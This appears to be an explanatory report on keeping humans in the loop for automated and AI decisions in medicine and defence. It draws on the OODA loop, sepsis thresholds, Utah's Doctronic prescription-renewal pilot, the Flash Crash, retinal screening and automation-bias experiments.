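1. Observing and orienting merge into recognition. The F-35 fighter, for example, combines data from its radar, cameras and communication links into a single picture on the pilot's visor.
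2. Recognition becomes anticipation. The system forecasts what an adversary may do next, so that forces can prepare for several possibilities.
3. Anticipating and deciding merge into prediction. When the system's confidence in a prediction passes a threshold that people set earlier, it acts without a further human decision.

White calls the result "predict-act". Boyd wanted to go through the loop faster than an adversary, whereas a predict-act system is designed to forecast the adversary's move and act before it happens, which it can do without any explanation of why the adversary would make that move. White's examples include the Phalanx gun, which ships use against incoming missiles, and the Iron Dome air-defence system. Phalanx entered service in 1980, so the idea of setting conditions in advance is much older than current AI. Applying that idea to less predictable targets and to larger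 decisions, such as which plan a commander should follow, is newer.

Automatic treatment on the sepsis ward is a predict-act system. The important human decision is the threshold, which the hospital sets before the patient arrives. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has sepsis, *B* the benefit of treating someone who has it, and *H* the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment does more good than harm on average when

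*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If the benefit is 19 times the harm, the hospital should treat anyone whose probability of sepsis is above 1/20, or 5%. For a patient with damaged kidneys, whom the antibiotic could injure, the benefit might be only four times the harm, which would raise the threshold to 1/5, or 20%. A doctor at the bedside can adjust for this. A hospital that chooses a single threshold in advance applies the same ratio to everybody and can program exceptions only for circumstances it has foreseen. The calculation also assumes that the software's scores are accurate probabilities, meaning that about 20 of every 100 patients with a score of 20% have sepsis.

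A stricter threshold usually reduces false alarms but misses more patients with sepsis. Suppose it raised the software's specificity from 90% to 98% but lowered its sensitivity from 80% to 60%. The ward would treat 19 patients unnecessarily instead of 95, and miss 20 patients with sepsis instead of 10. Any threshold strict enough to exclude the man with the misleading chart would also exclude patients with sepsis whose charts look like his.

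White worries that an adversary could feed such a system false data, that a model trained on past events will miss unprecedented ones, and that two opposing systems could escalate a crisis before anyone understood it, as trading algorithms did in the 2010 Flash Crash. The table lists the safeguards he proposes, with possible equivalents on the ward.

| White's safeguard | Possible equivalent for sepsis software |
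|---|---|
| Commanders set the required confidence for each kind of situation | The hospital requires a higher score before treating patients with damaged kidneys |
| "Circuit-breakers" and filters that detect anomalies | The software stops and calls a doctor if alerts suddenly double |
| Restraint as the automatic response to uncertainty | In doubtful cases, the software orders a blood test instead of a drug |
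| Teams that try to fool their own system | Staff enter test charts with steroids, exercise or missing results |
| Random audits in which staff reconstruct the machine's reasoning by hand | For a random sample of alerts, a doctor works out from the raw data why each one appeared |

White gives no evidence on how well these measures work. Restraint limits the harm from unforeseen errors if the software detects that it is uncertain, but testing finds only the failures that the team thinks to test for.

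A reader commenting on White's article objects that he treats orientation as merely the second step. The reader considers the fused picture on a pilot's visor to be better observation, and argues that merging observation with orientation may bypass orientation instead of speeding it up. The reader adds that a confidence score reflects choices people made months or years earlier about training data, labels and expected enemy behaviour, so the system already has an orientation built in when it reaches the battlefield, and its users may not know what that orientation is.

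The same commenter also challenges White's use of the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that experienced people often recognise a situation and act without comparing options. White says that the new systems automate this recognition. But according to the commenter, Klein's experts also notice what is missing, imagine how a plan could fail and build a causal story. The software on the ward can match the man's chart to a pattern, but a clinician has to ask why someone with severe sepsis would be comfortable. The commenter would keep these tasks for people and add pauses in which they ask which piece of evidence would most change the assessment. For the man with the false alert, a second pulse reading after ten minutes would provide that evidence.

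I find the objection convincing for the ward, where the causal story distinguishes the man from a septic patient with the same readings. It is less convincing for Phalanx, because a missile leaves no time for a causal story and there are few possible explanations. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, shares the concern about orientation and adds that several AI systems of varying reliability may each reinterpret the same event. A hospital would have this problem if its sepsis software relied on an LLM's summary of the notes, and that summary left out the physiotherapy.

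### Oversight as a second loop

So far the doctor's loop has been about the patient. A different approach gives the overseer a separate loop about the AI system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) place the AI and its users in a "task layer" and put an "oversight layer" around it. The overseers monitor the task layer, assess the risks, decide whether to intervene, do so if needed, and then monitor the effects. Gaube and colleagues derive this from cybernetics instead of Boyd, but monitoring resembles observing, and assessing risk is a large part of orienting.

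Gaube and colleagues give the example of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. In real-time oversight of a single case, a radiologist notices a false result, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. In systemic oversight, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many cases. If the software performs badly for some patients, a hospital committee can restrict its use to other patients, or a clinical lead can suspend it and inform the manufacturer. Gaube and colleagues also include a compliance layer for enforcing laws and contracts.

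One person can belong to both loops. When the doctor on the ward dismisses the man's alert, she is both treating a patient and correcting the software. If she also reports the error, a safety officer may discover that 30 of the 95 false alerts involved patients on steroids, a pattern no single doctor would see enough cases to recognise. The developers could then change how the software uses the white-cell count, which would prevent later errors that individual reviewers might have missed.

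This second loop still works when nobody approves individual treatments, so it could compensate for losing the doctor's review at A3. But it is slower, and some patients will already have received the wrong treatment by the time a pattern appears. It can also miss errors of omission. The software raised no alert for the confused woman, so there was no alert to override, and the safety officer will find her case only by searching for patients whom the software did not flag but doctors later treated for sepsis.

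Gaube and colleagues set out conditions for the loop to work. Overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and intervening must be practical in the circumstances. For example, a night nurse may see that the software is ordering antibiotics for patients who look well, but lack the authority to stop it. She then has responsibility without control, which Gaube and colleagues consider one of the most serious failures of oversight.

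They applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who did what exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the work to the other. These exercises only described oversight, so they show that the framework can reveal gaps in a plan, but not that it reduces harm.

### Does the model transfer to medicine?

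The loop fits some parts of medicine better than others, largely because some decisions allow more time. In anaesthesia, a patient's blood pressure can collapse within seconds. Warner and colleagues argue that this leaves effectively no time to deliberate, whereas sepsis alerts give clinicians time to reflect, consult others and respond in stages. They also point out that an anaesthetist knows how to respond to an oxygen reading of 88% and can verify it, but can't check a predicted risk of 0.73 in the same way. Asking her to approve each AI recommendation in an emergency would probably either delay treatment or lead her to respond by reflex.

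A human check can still work in seconds if it is narrow enough. An automated external defibrillator analyses the heart's rhythm and determines whether to advise a shock. On many models, a bystander then presses the button after making sure that nobody is touching the patient. The designers have given her one thing to check that she can see and the machine can't detect, which is an "unknown known" in Preece's terms. She doesn't review the rhythm, which she couldn't interpret.

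Where there is more time, speed is a weaker reason to remove the clinician. In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, Daniels (2021) warns even military readers that faster decisions are not necessarily better and that timing matters too. The doctor who waited ten minutes to retake the man's pulse made a slower but more accurate decision. Sepsis can kill within hours, so she could not wait a day, but she had time to go to his bedside.

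Much of the argument for predict-act also doesn't apply in medicine, because there is no adversary. Sepsis software doesn't have to act before an attacker who will also try to deceive it, as a missile-defence system does. Unprecedented cases are still a danger, since a hospital may admit patients unlike those in the training data or start using a new drug that changes blood results.

Without an adversary, a mistaken orientation can also last longer. A pilot who misreads a dogfight usually finds out within seconds, because his opponent exploits the mistake. The man who received an unnecessary antibiotic goes home well, and nobody discovers the error. Hospitals therefore have to collect feedback deliberately, for example by checking later whether treated patients had an infection.

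Daniels raises an objection close to Storr's, doubting that the loop scales beyond one-on-one combat, because an organisation's many loops depend on each other. If a hospital's laboratory takes two hours to report a result, software that analyses it in a second hardly shortens the wait for treatment.

Very little clinical research has tested the OODA loop as a model of how people work with AI. The divisions by Preece and Blaha are conceptual, White's account is an essay on military command, and the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues involved no clinicians or patients. Even outside work on the OODA loop, there is little research on how clinicians decide what to do with an AI's output. Warner and colleagues write that research on AI in surgery and anaesthesia has largely neglected this decision and concentrated on the accuracy of models and their adoption by hospitals. They recommend realistic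 simulations that record how clinicians reason as a case develops, as well as whether they accept the advice.

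## Why is removing the human argued to be dangerous?

Removing the human means nobody approves the AI's individual actions, which is the step from A2 to A3 on Liu and Liu's scale. Critics argue that this is dangerous because software lacks facts about the patient, fails on unfamiliar cases, and repeats one mistake across many patients. They also argue that it can set off other automated systems faster than anyone can stop them, and that nobody is left to notice harm that develops slowly. A prescription pilot in Utah has become a test case for these arguments because the plan is to withdraw the doctor in stages.

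### The Utah prescription pilot

On 6 January 2026, Utah announced that Doctronic, a health technology company, would use AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. They had signed the agreement in October 2025, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. A 2024 state law lets officials temporarily waive state rules for companies testing AI. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, counts 192 eligible drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

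According to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, the patient proves her identity online, and a chatbot asks about her prescriptions and medical history. It checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription and, if it finds no problem, recommends a renewal. Otherwise it passes her to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

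The plan has three phases, with patient numbers from Healthesystems and Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

| Phase | Patients | What the doctor does | Position of the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy | In the loop |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Reviews each renewal afterwards | On the loop |
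| Three | Everyone after that | Reviews a random sample | Out of the loop for most renewals |

A doctor must still approve every renewal in Doctronic's Utah pilot, according to the latest known status, reported in October 2026 by the Hungarian news site Origo in *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). In January, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required", which describes a later stage of the plan, not how the pilot started. The state's own status page, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, still placed the pilot in phase one about three months after the launch, as did Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* after seven months.

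Accounts also differ on the numbers. Medical Economics (2026) gives the figure as 250 reviews per drug class rather than 250 in total, and Fierce Healthcare expects doctors to check only 10% of cases in phase two. Under either count, reaching 250 doesn't automatically end individual review, because the state also requires consistent safety in phase one.

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who skip this may stay on outdated treatment for years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor reviews every renewal in phase one, so the pilot already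 meets the standard of care. This is a good defence of phase one, but not of phases two and three, which remove that safeguard. The state later set up a working group with the board and dropped two drugs from the list.

### The data leave out facts about the patient

1. Whether a treatment is safe can depend on facts that the software doesn't have.
2. A clinician who reviews the case may know these facts or be able to find them out.
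3. So removing her lets through errors that she could have stopped.

The state's own analysis supports the claim about missing facts. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares a full health record with the pharmacy data Doctronic uses, which show little more than which drugs a patient has collected. Only the health record would show that her kidneys are getting worse, that her blood pressure is now too low, or that a hospital doctor stopped the drug last month. The chatbot can ask about these things, but she may not know her kidney results or think to mention a new diagnosis.

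The claim about the reviewer is weaker, because a Doctronic doctor who reads only the chatbot's summary lacks the same facts that the software lacks. The patient's own doctor, or one with access to her full record, is much more likely to have them. The argument therefore supports better data as much as it supports a human reviewer. In May, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, but let them decline both.

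The office considered this enough partly because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum it proposed requiring recent laboratory results before Doctronic renews certain blood thinners, which were on the list. Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board, gives blood thinners as his example of the danger, because they can make a stomach ulcer bleed severely if the patient has developed one since her last prescription.

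### Models fail on unfamiliar cases

1. A model learns from past cases and may be wrong about a patient who differs from them.
2. It may give no sign that it is wrong.
3. A clinician is more likely to notice that the case is unusual and reason about it.
4. So unusual patients are safer with a clinician.

A model can perform much worse in a new hospital than its developer reported. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that a model from the records company Epic flagged only 33% of patients with sepsis at a Michigan hospital system. The gap may reflect differences in how the researchers and Epic defined sepsis, as well as differences between the patients. Epic later revised the model.

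Doctronic's software passes uncertain cases to a doctor, but this doesn't catch mistakes it makes with high confidence. A short trial is unlikely to reveal such mistakes if they are rare. If the software made a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 renewals, the probability that 250 renewals contained no such error would be 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%. Doctors could review all 250 carefully, find nothing wrong, and still know little about this risk.

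However, rare cases are also difficult for clinicians. A family doctor may see a particular rare disease once in her career, while a large language model has probably processed many descriptions of it. Her advantage is greatest when the case is new to everyone, such as an interaction with a newly marketed drug, or when she can examine the patient.

### One faulty model repeats its mistake

1. An organisation uses the same model for all its patients.
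2. A fault in it affects every patient with the relevant feature.
3. Reviewers who reason differently from the model would stop some of these errors.
4. So removing them lets a single fault injure many people.

Repetition doesn't by itself increase the number of errors. If 100 doctors each handle 1,000 renewals a year and get 1% wrong, they make 1,000 mistakes in total. A single model with the same error rate also makes 1,000 mistakes on those 100,000 renewals.

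Unlike the mistakes of separate doctors, the model's mistakes are linked. Suppose an update makes it overlook that omeprazole, a common stomach drug, can weaken clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots. It would then renew the combination for every patient who takes both. It's unlikely that 100 doctors would all forget the interaction at once. A second opinion from the same model would probably repeat the error.

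But developers can also correct the model for everyone at once, which is impossible with 100 doctors who have different bad habits. The total harm therefore depends on how soon somebody finds the fault. Doctors who approve each case may find it, but a pharmacist or a safety team that tests every update on known drug interactions may also find it.

### Automated systems can react to each other too fast

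1. Automated systems respond to each other's actions.
2. These responses can amplify a small disturbance.
3. This can happen faster than a person can understand it and intervene.
4. So a person who only monitors the systems may be unable to prevent the harm.

The standard example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*:

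1. At 2:32 pm, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them, often to each other.
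3. This increased the trading volume, so the investor's program sold faster, even though much of the volume came from the same contracts changing hands.
4. In 14 seconds, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
5. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price stopped falling and then recovered.

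The disruption spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from those of moments before, and exchanges later cancelled them. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that the high-frequency traders didn't change how they traded as prices fell. In Boyd's terms, the programs didn't reorient when the situation changed.

The same investor had sold at least as many contracts in a single day during the previous 12 months, entering some orders by hand and using programs that took price and time into account for others. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on the day of the crash. This suggests that human involvement helped, but that a program that slowed down when prices fell would have helped too. An automatic brake stopped the crash, and nobody could have diagnosed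 the problem in those 14 seconds.

Medicine rarely meets the argument's conditions. One program might give a patient fluids for low blood pressure while another gives him a drug to remove fluid for heart failure, with each responding to the other's effects. This cycle would take hours, so a nurse who knew that both programs were acting could stop it. The argument is stronger for connected devices that adjust a fast-acting drug automatically. Errors there are also more serious than in a market, because a drug can't be taken back once it has been injected.

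### Nobody notices slow harm

1. Some harm takes months to appear, or shows up only as a small increase across many patients.
2. Clinicians who see patients regularly have a chance to notice it.
3. Automation removes some of these contacts without giving anyone else the task.
4. So the harm continues for longer.

The American College of Physicians argues against relying on a chatbot for prescription renewals in Utah because a renewal request can be a chance to discover that a patient's condition is getting worse or that her medicine is causing a complication. If she receives 90 days of tablets after answering a chatbot's questions, she may not talk to a doctor for another three months.

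The state reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. This is reassuring about immediate harm, but a patient who received a 90-day supply at launch would only just have finished it by then. If a renewed drug slowly damages her kidneys, the hospital that eventually treats her may not connect the damage to Doctronic.

Yet reviewing cases one at a time is a poor way to find slow or widespread harm. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that helped select patients for extra care, using predicted costs as a measure of need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software underestimated how ill Black patients were. Doctors considered many of the referrals individually, but the researchers found the bias by comparing scores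 with health across thousands of patients. This argument supports having a person or team track outcomes, which is the second loop that Gaube and colleagues describe.

### The case for removing the reviewer

Supporters of autonomous AI can accept many of these dangers and reply that the alternative is dangerous too.

Clinicians make mistakes. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker et al., 2023) estimated that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables about 795,000 Americans a year. Doctors also disagree with each other. In the Utah pilot, when one doctor wanted more information before approving a renewal, a second doctor usually considered the request unnecessary. A reviewer may therefore add errors as well as remove them, which is Emanuel's objection to human oversight.

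The Utah office cites an estimate that 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and says that new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. Without the AI, these patients might not get their prescriptions renewed at all.

**Delay can injure people.** Someone who runs out of clopidogrel soon after receiving a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, could have a fatal clot. But the drug can also cause serious bleeding, so renewing it carries risks too. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, and about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. Even by his figures, easier access could prevent at most 37,500 of those deaths. His 30% also includes patients who can't afford the drug, and automatic renewal wouldn't lower its price.

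**Removing a reviewer who only clicks "approve" may take away little protection.** The Utah office says clinicians often approve prescription renewals from a queue with little individual review, though it acknowledges that national data on this are limited. Pharmacists in Utah can already give emergency refills of some medicines without a prescriber's approval.

Better access is a strong reason to use AI for renewals, but a weaker reason to remove the doctor. Patients in phase one can already make a request at any hour, with a doctor approving the result. Phases two and three would also shorten the wait and reduce doctors' work, which might lower costs or free doctors to see other patients. The state didn't have robust evidence of any benefit in its three-month update because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

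### Screening for diabetic retinopathy

Eye screening shows that a machine can work safely enough without a human reviewing each case. Diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels, can cause blindness and often has no early symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular checks. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that analyses photographs of the retina without a clinician interpreting them. The software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months.

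*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The AI system had a specificity of 91% and a sensitivity of 87%, so it missed about one in eight patients who needed a referral.

Screening by AI alone can still be better than the alternative, because many people with diabetes never get an eye examination. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people to either immediate AI screening or referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist.

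Screening for diabetic retinopathy also avoids several of the dangers above. Most of the relevant information is in the photograph, and the disease usually develops slowly enough for a later screening to catch a missed case. The software reads the image without a human, but a specialist examines anyone it refers, so a human is still in the loop for treatment. Missing facts remain a problem because the software looks only for that disease, while a specialist might also notice glaucoma or a tumour.

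Retinal imaging AI is now established enough that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, is revising how it pays for the technology. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) lists it among the software services that would move to a new payment category in 2027.

### What the company's 99.2% figure shows

Doctronic told Utah's regulators that its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. This suggests that the AI rarely proposes a very different treatment for common, short-term complaints.

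The figure is much weaker evidence about renewals, because choosing a treatment for a sore throat is a different task from judging whether someone should stay on a blood thinner. The company also ran the comparison itself and measured agreement with doctors, not patient outcomes. The Associated Press describes a company study of 500 telehealth consultations, without independent review, in which the AI's diagnoses matched the doctors' only 80% of the time. If these are the same 500 cases, the AI and the doctors agreed on the treatment but not the diagnosis in at least 96 of them. Many illnesses call for the same treatment, such as rest and fluids, so agreement on treatment is an easy test.

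High agreement can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose that 970 of 1,000 renewals are safe and 30 are dangerous. Software that approved all 1,000 would agree with a perfect doctor 97% of the time but catch none of the dangerous ones. For a safety decision, the important number is how many of the 30 it stops.

Results from the pilot's first five months are more relevant because they concern actual renewals. The table converts the percentages Fierce Healthcare reported into approximate numbers per 1,000 requests.

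| AI's recommendation | Doctors' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, but the second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor approved | 22 |
| Refer to a doctor | Reviewing doctor agreed | 193 |
| Refer to a doctor | Reviewing doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

The first doctor disagreed with 9% of the AI's renewals, far more than the 0.8% in the company's earlier comparison. A second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so her review could only lower the disagreement rate. Counting approval by either doctor reduces it to 3%. Both doctors also relied on information that the AI had gathered, so they could miss the same facts.

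The 22 renewals that neither doctor approved would have gone to the pharmacy in phase three unless a pharmacist stopped them. They weren't necessarily harmful. In its earlier update, the state reported that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as posing no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. The sample was small, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

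Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more of the 87 requests that it referred unnecessarily, but the same adjustment risks approving some of the 193 that needed a doctor. Utah set a stricter condition for Nolla Health, whose AI began prescribing acne creams in October 2026. To move to a phase with less review, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement and must catch every patient who doesn't qualify for the drug. The second requirement directly addresses dangerous errors, although the first 100 patients may include very few who don't qualify.

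### Does federal law allow it?

Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh criticised the pilot in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* summarises their argument. They doubt that automatic renewal will solve the problem of patients not taking their medicines, because cost, side effects and complicated treatment schedules also contribute. They also warn that the pilot could lead to AI writing first prescriptions, which Nolla's AI has since begun to do.

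Their legal objection is that Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones. It raises two separate questions:

- **Is the software a medical device?** If so, the FDA would normally have to authorise it before anyone used it, even in a pilot. Gerke says that it doesn't appear to have gone through this review. Doctronic's executives treat the AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission.
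- **May an AI authorise a refill?** Federal law requires authorisation from a "practitioner licensed by law", which Gerke reads as a human. The proposed Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would allow AI to prescribe under certain conditions. Its supporters' wish to change the law fits her reading, but a proposed bill doesn't settle what the current law means.

The question about refills is less pressing while a licensed doctor approves every renewal, but it becomes unavoidable in phase two, when the AI would issue renewals before the doctor sees them. The question about devices already applies. Gerke thinks the pilot might violate federal law, but the FDA had taken no enforcement action when she commented. The agency has since said it hasn't authorised any AI chatbots but wants to encourage innovation. The pilot's legality therefore remains unresolved, and who is responsible for an error is a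 separate question.

### Which arguments apply to every task?

The arguments about repeated mistakes and slow harm apply wherever one model makes decisions for many people. Even retinal screening needs someone to check each new version of the software and find out what happened to the patients it cleared. These arguments justify monitoring across cases, but not requiring a person to approve every case.

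How strong the other arguments are depends on the task. Missing facts and unfamiliar cases are strong reasons to keep a reviewer if mistakes are hard to reverse, unusual patients are common or especially vulnerable, and the reviewer has time to find the missing information. Dangerous interactions between automated systems matter mainly when events move too fast for people, and an automatic brake may then protect patients better than a reviewer.

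| Task | What a mistake can do | Time for a person to check | Should a person approve each case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading retinal photographs | Delay treatment, usually until the next screening | Days, but specialists are scarce | Usually not, if the software has passed a clinical trial |
| Prescribing a mild acne cream | Irritate the skin until the patient stops using it | Days | Probably not, after a supervised trial |
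| Renewing a blood thinner | Cause fatal bleeding or, if the patient runs out, a fatal clot | Days, if she asks early enough | Yes, someone who can see her full record |
| Starting antibiotics for sepsis | Cause side effects or, if treatment comes too late, death | Minutes to hours | Yes, if a doctor can examine the patient promptly |
| Giving a shock from an implanted defibrillator | Cause pain or, if the shock doesn't come, death | Seconds | No, because nobody could respond in time |

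These are judgements about typical cases, and a patient's circumstances can change them. They suggest that Utah should relax review separately for each kind of drug, since 250 uneventful renewals of a cholesterol drug are almost no evidence of how safely blood thinners would be renewed.

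## How often do people follow AI advice that is wrong?

In experiments, clinicians make more mistakes when an AI system gives them wrong advice, and many abandon their own correct diagnoses. In a Swedish study of ear infections, doctors and medical students gave up 174 of 322 correct diagnoses after seeing a wrong suggestion. The rate varies with the task, the people and what the researchers compare the mistakes with.

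### Compared with what?

Researchers can compare people's accuracy when AI advice is wrong with their accuracy when it is right, or with their accuracy when they get no advice. The difference in accuracy between right and wrong advice combines two effects, since right advice may raise accuracy while wrong advice lowers it. Only the comparison with no advice shows whether patients would have been better off without the software.

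The data for both comparisons come from *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025). The 259 participants, mostly primary care doctors, looked at 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each and classified each one as a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum or an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with a probability for each diagnosis that appeared to come from an AI system. One of the researchers had made up these probabilities, which favoured the wrong diagnosis for three of the photographs.

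| AI's suggestion | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (18 photographs) | 67% | 83% | +16 points |
| Wrong (3 photographs) | 41% | 25% | −16 points |

Setting 25% against 83% makes wrong advice look as if it costs 58 points. But the three photographs were harder to begin with, and right advice had raised the other figure. Measured against the participants' own earlier answers, the loss was 16 points. (The 83% is the published figure. The study's counts of individual decisions work out at 78%, but they match the published results for wrong advice.)

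People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the advice. Participants abandoned a correct diagnosis on the second viewing 9% of the time when the AI agreed with it and 54% of the time when the AI disagreed. Inconsistency probably explains only a small part of the effect, although people may waver more on harder photographs. The study could have measured this inconsistency by having a group view the photographs twice without AI.

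A doctor can agree with a wrong AI suggestion without following it, because the two may make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment that separates following the AI from agreeing with it by coincidence. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions for every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only about half, chosen at random.

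When the assistant was wrong, doctors' leading diagnosis matched its mistake in 56% of consultations if they could see its suggestion and 39% if they couldn't. Doctors would have made most of these mistakes anyway, so counting all 56% as deference would overstate the effect of the advice. Seeing the advice may explain the remaining 17 percentage points, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the advice had no effect. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

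Some studies can't measure how often people follow wrong advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* tested emergency doctors on X-rays for collapsed lungs, but used only images that the AI had read correctly, so accepting its advice could only help them.

### Radiologists and planted mistakes

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the best-known experiment on this question in medical imaging, compares wrong advice only with right advice. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Before rating each image, they saw a rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

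| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the advice was right. When it was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly, so a radiologist's approval would have been a poor check on the system for those images.

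The table doesn't show how much harm the advice did, because nobody rated the same images without AI. If the very experienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the 12 images correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 15 percentage points, or by about 35 if they would have rated 80% correctly. For the same reason, the table doesn't show whether they resisted the advice better than the other groups or were simply better at reading those images.

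In the ear study, doctors with at least 11 years of experience fell from 56% to 36% correct on the three photographs with wrong advice, while medical students fell from 35% to 17%. The experienced doctors remained more accurate, although they lost 20 percentage points and the students lost 18. The students lost more in proportion to where they started, since wrong advice roughly halved their accuracy. The study suggests that whether experience protects people depends partly on whether one counts all their mistakes or only those added by the advice.

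*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, found a sharper contrast. About 20 clinicians each reviewed four children's records, two of them with software that highlights signs of autism and suggests a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, clinicians who had completed their training were right 67% of the time, whereas trainees were never right. The published percentages imply that only about ten decisions involved wrong advice, so a few different answers would have changed the results. The trained clinicians also did slightly better when the software was wrong (67%) than when it was right (56%), which also suggests that the cases differed in difficulty or that the numbers are too small to interpret.

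### A baseline without AI

Jabbour and colleagues (2023, *JAMA*) did include decisions made without AI help. In their experiment, 457 clinicians, according to *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure (their lungs could no longer keep their blood gases at safe levels). Each description included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term lung damage, often from smoking) was the cause.

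Each clinician assessed two patients alone and six with predictions from an AI model. Some of the predictions came from a deliberately biased version of the model, which made systematic errors for patients with certain characteristics. The researchers also randomly assigned clinicians to see either the prediction alone or the prediction with an explanation, which marked the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives these results:

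| What the clinician saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard AI | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

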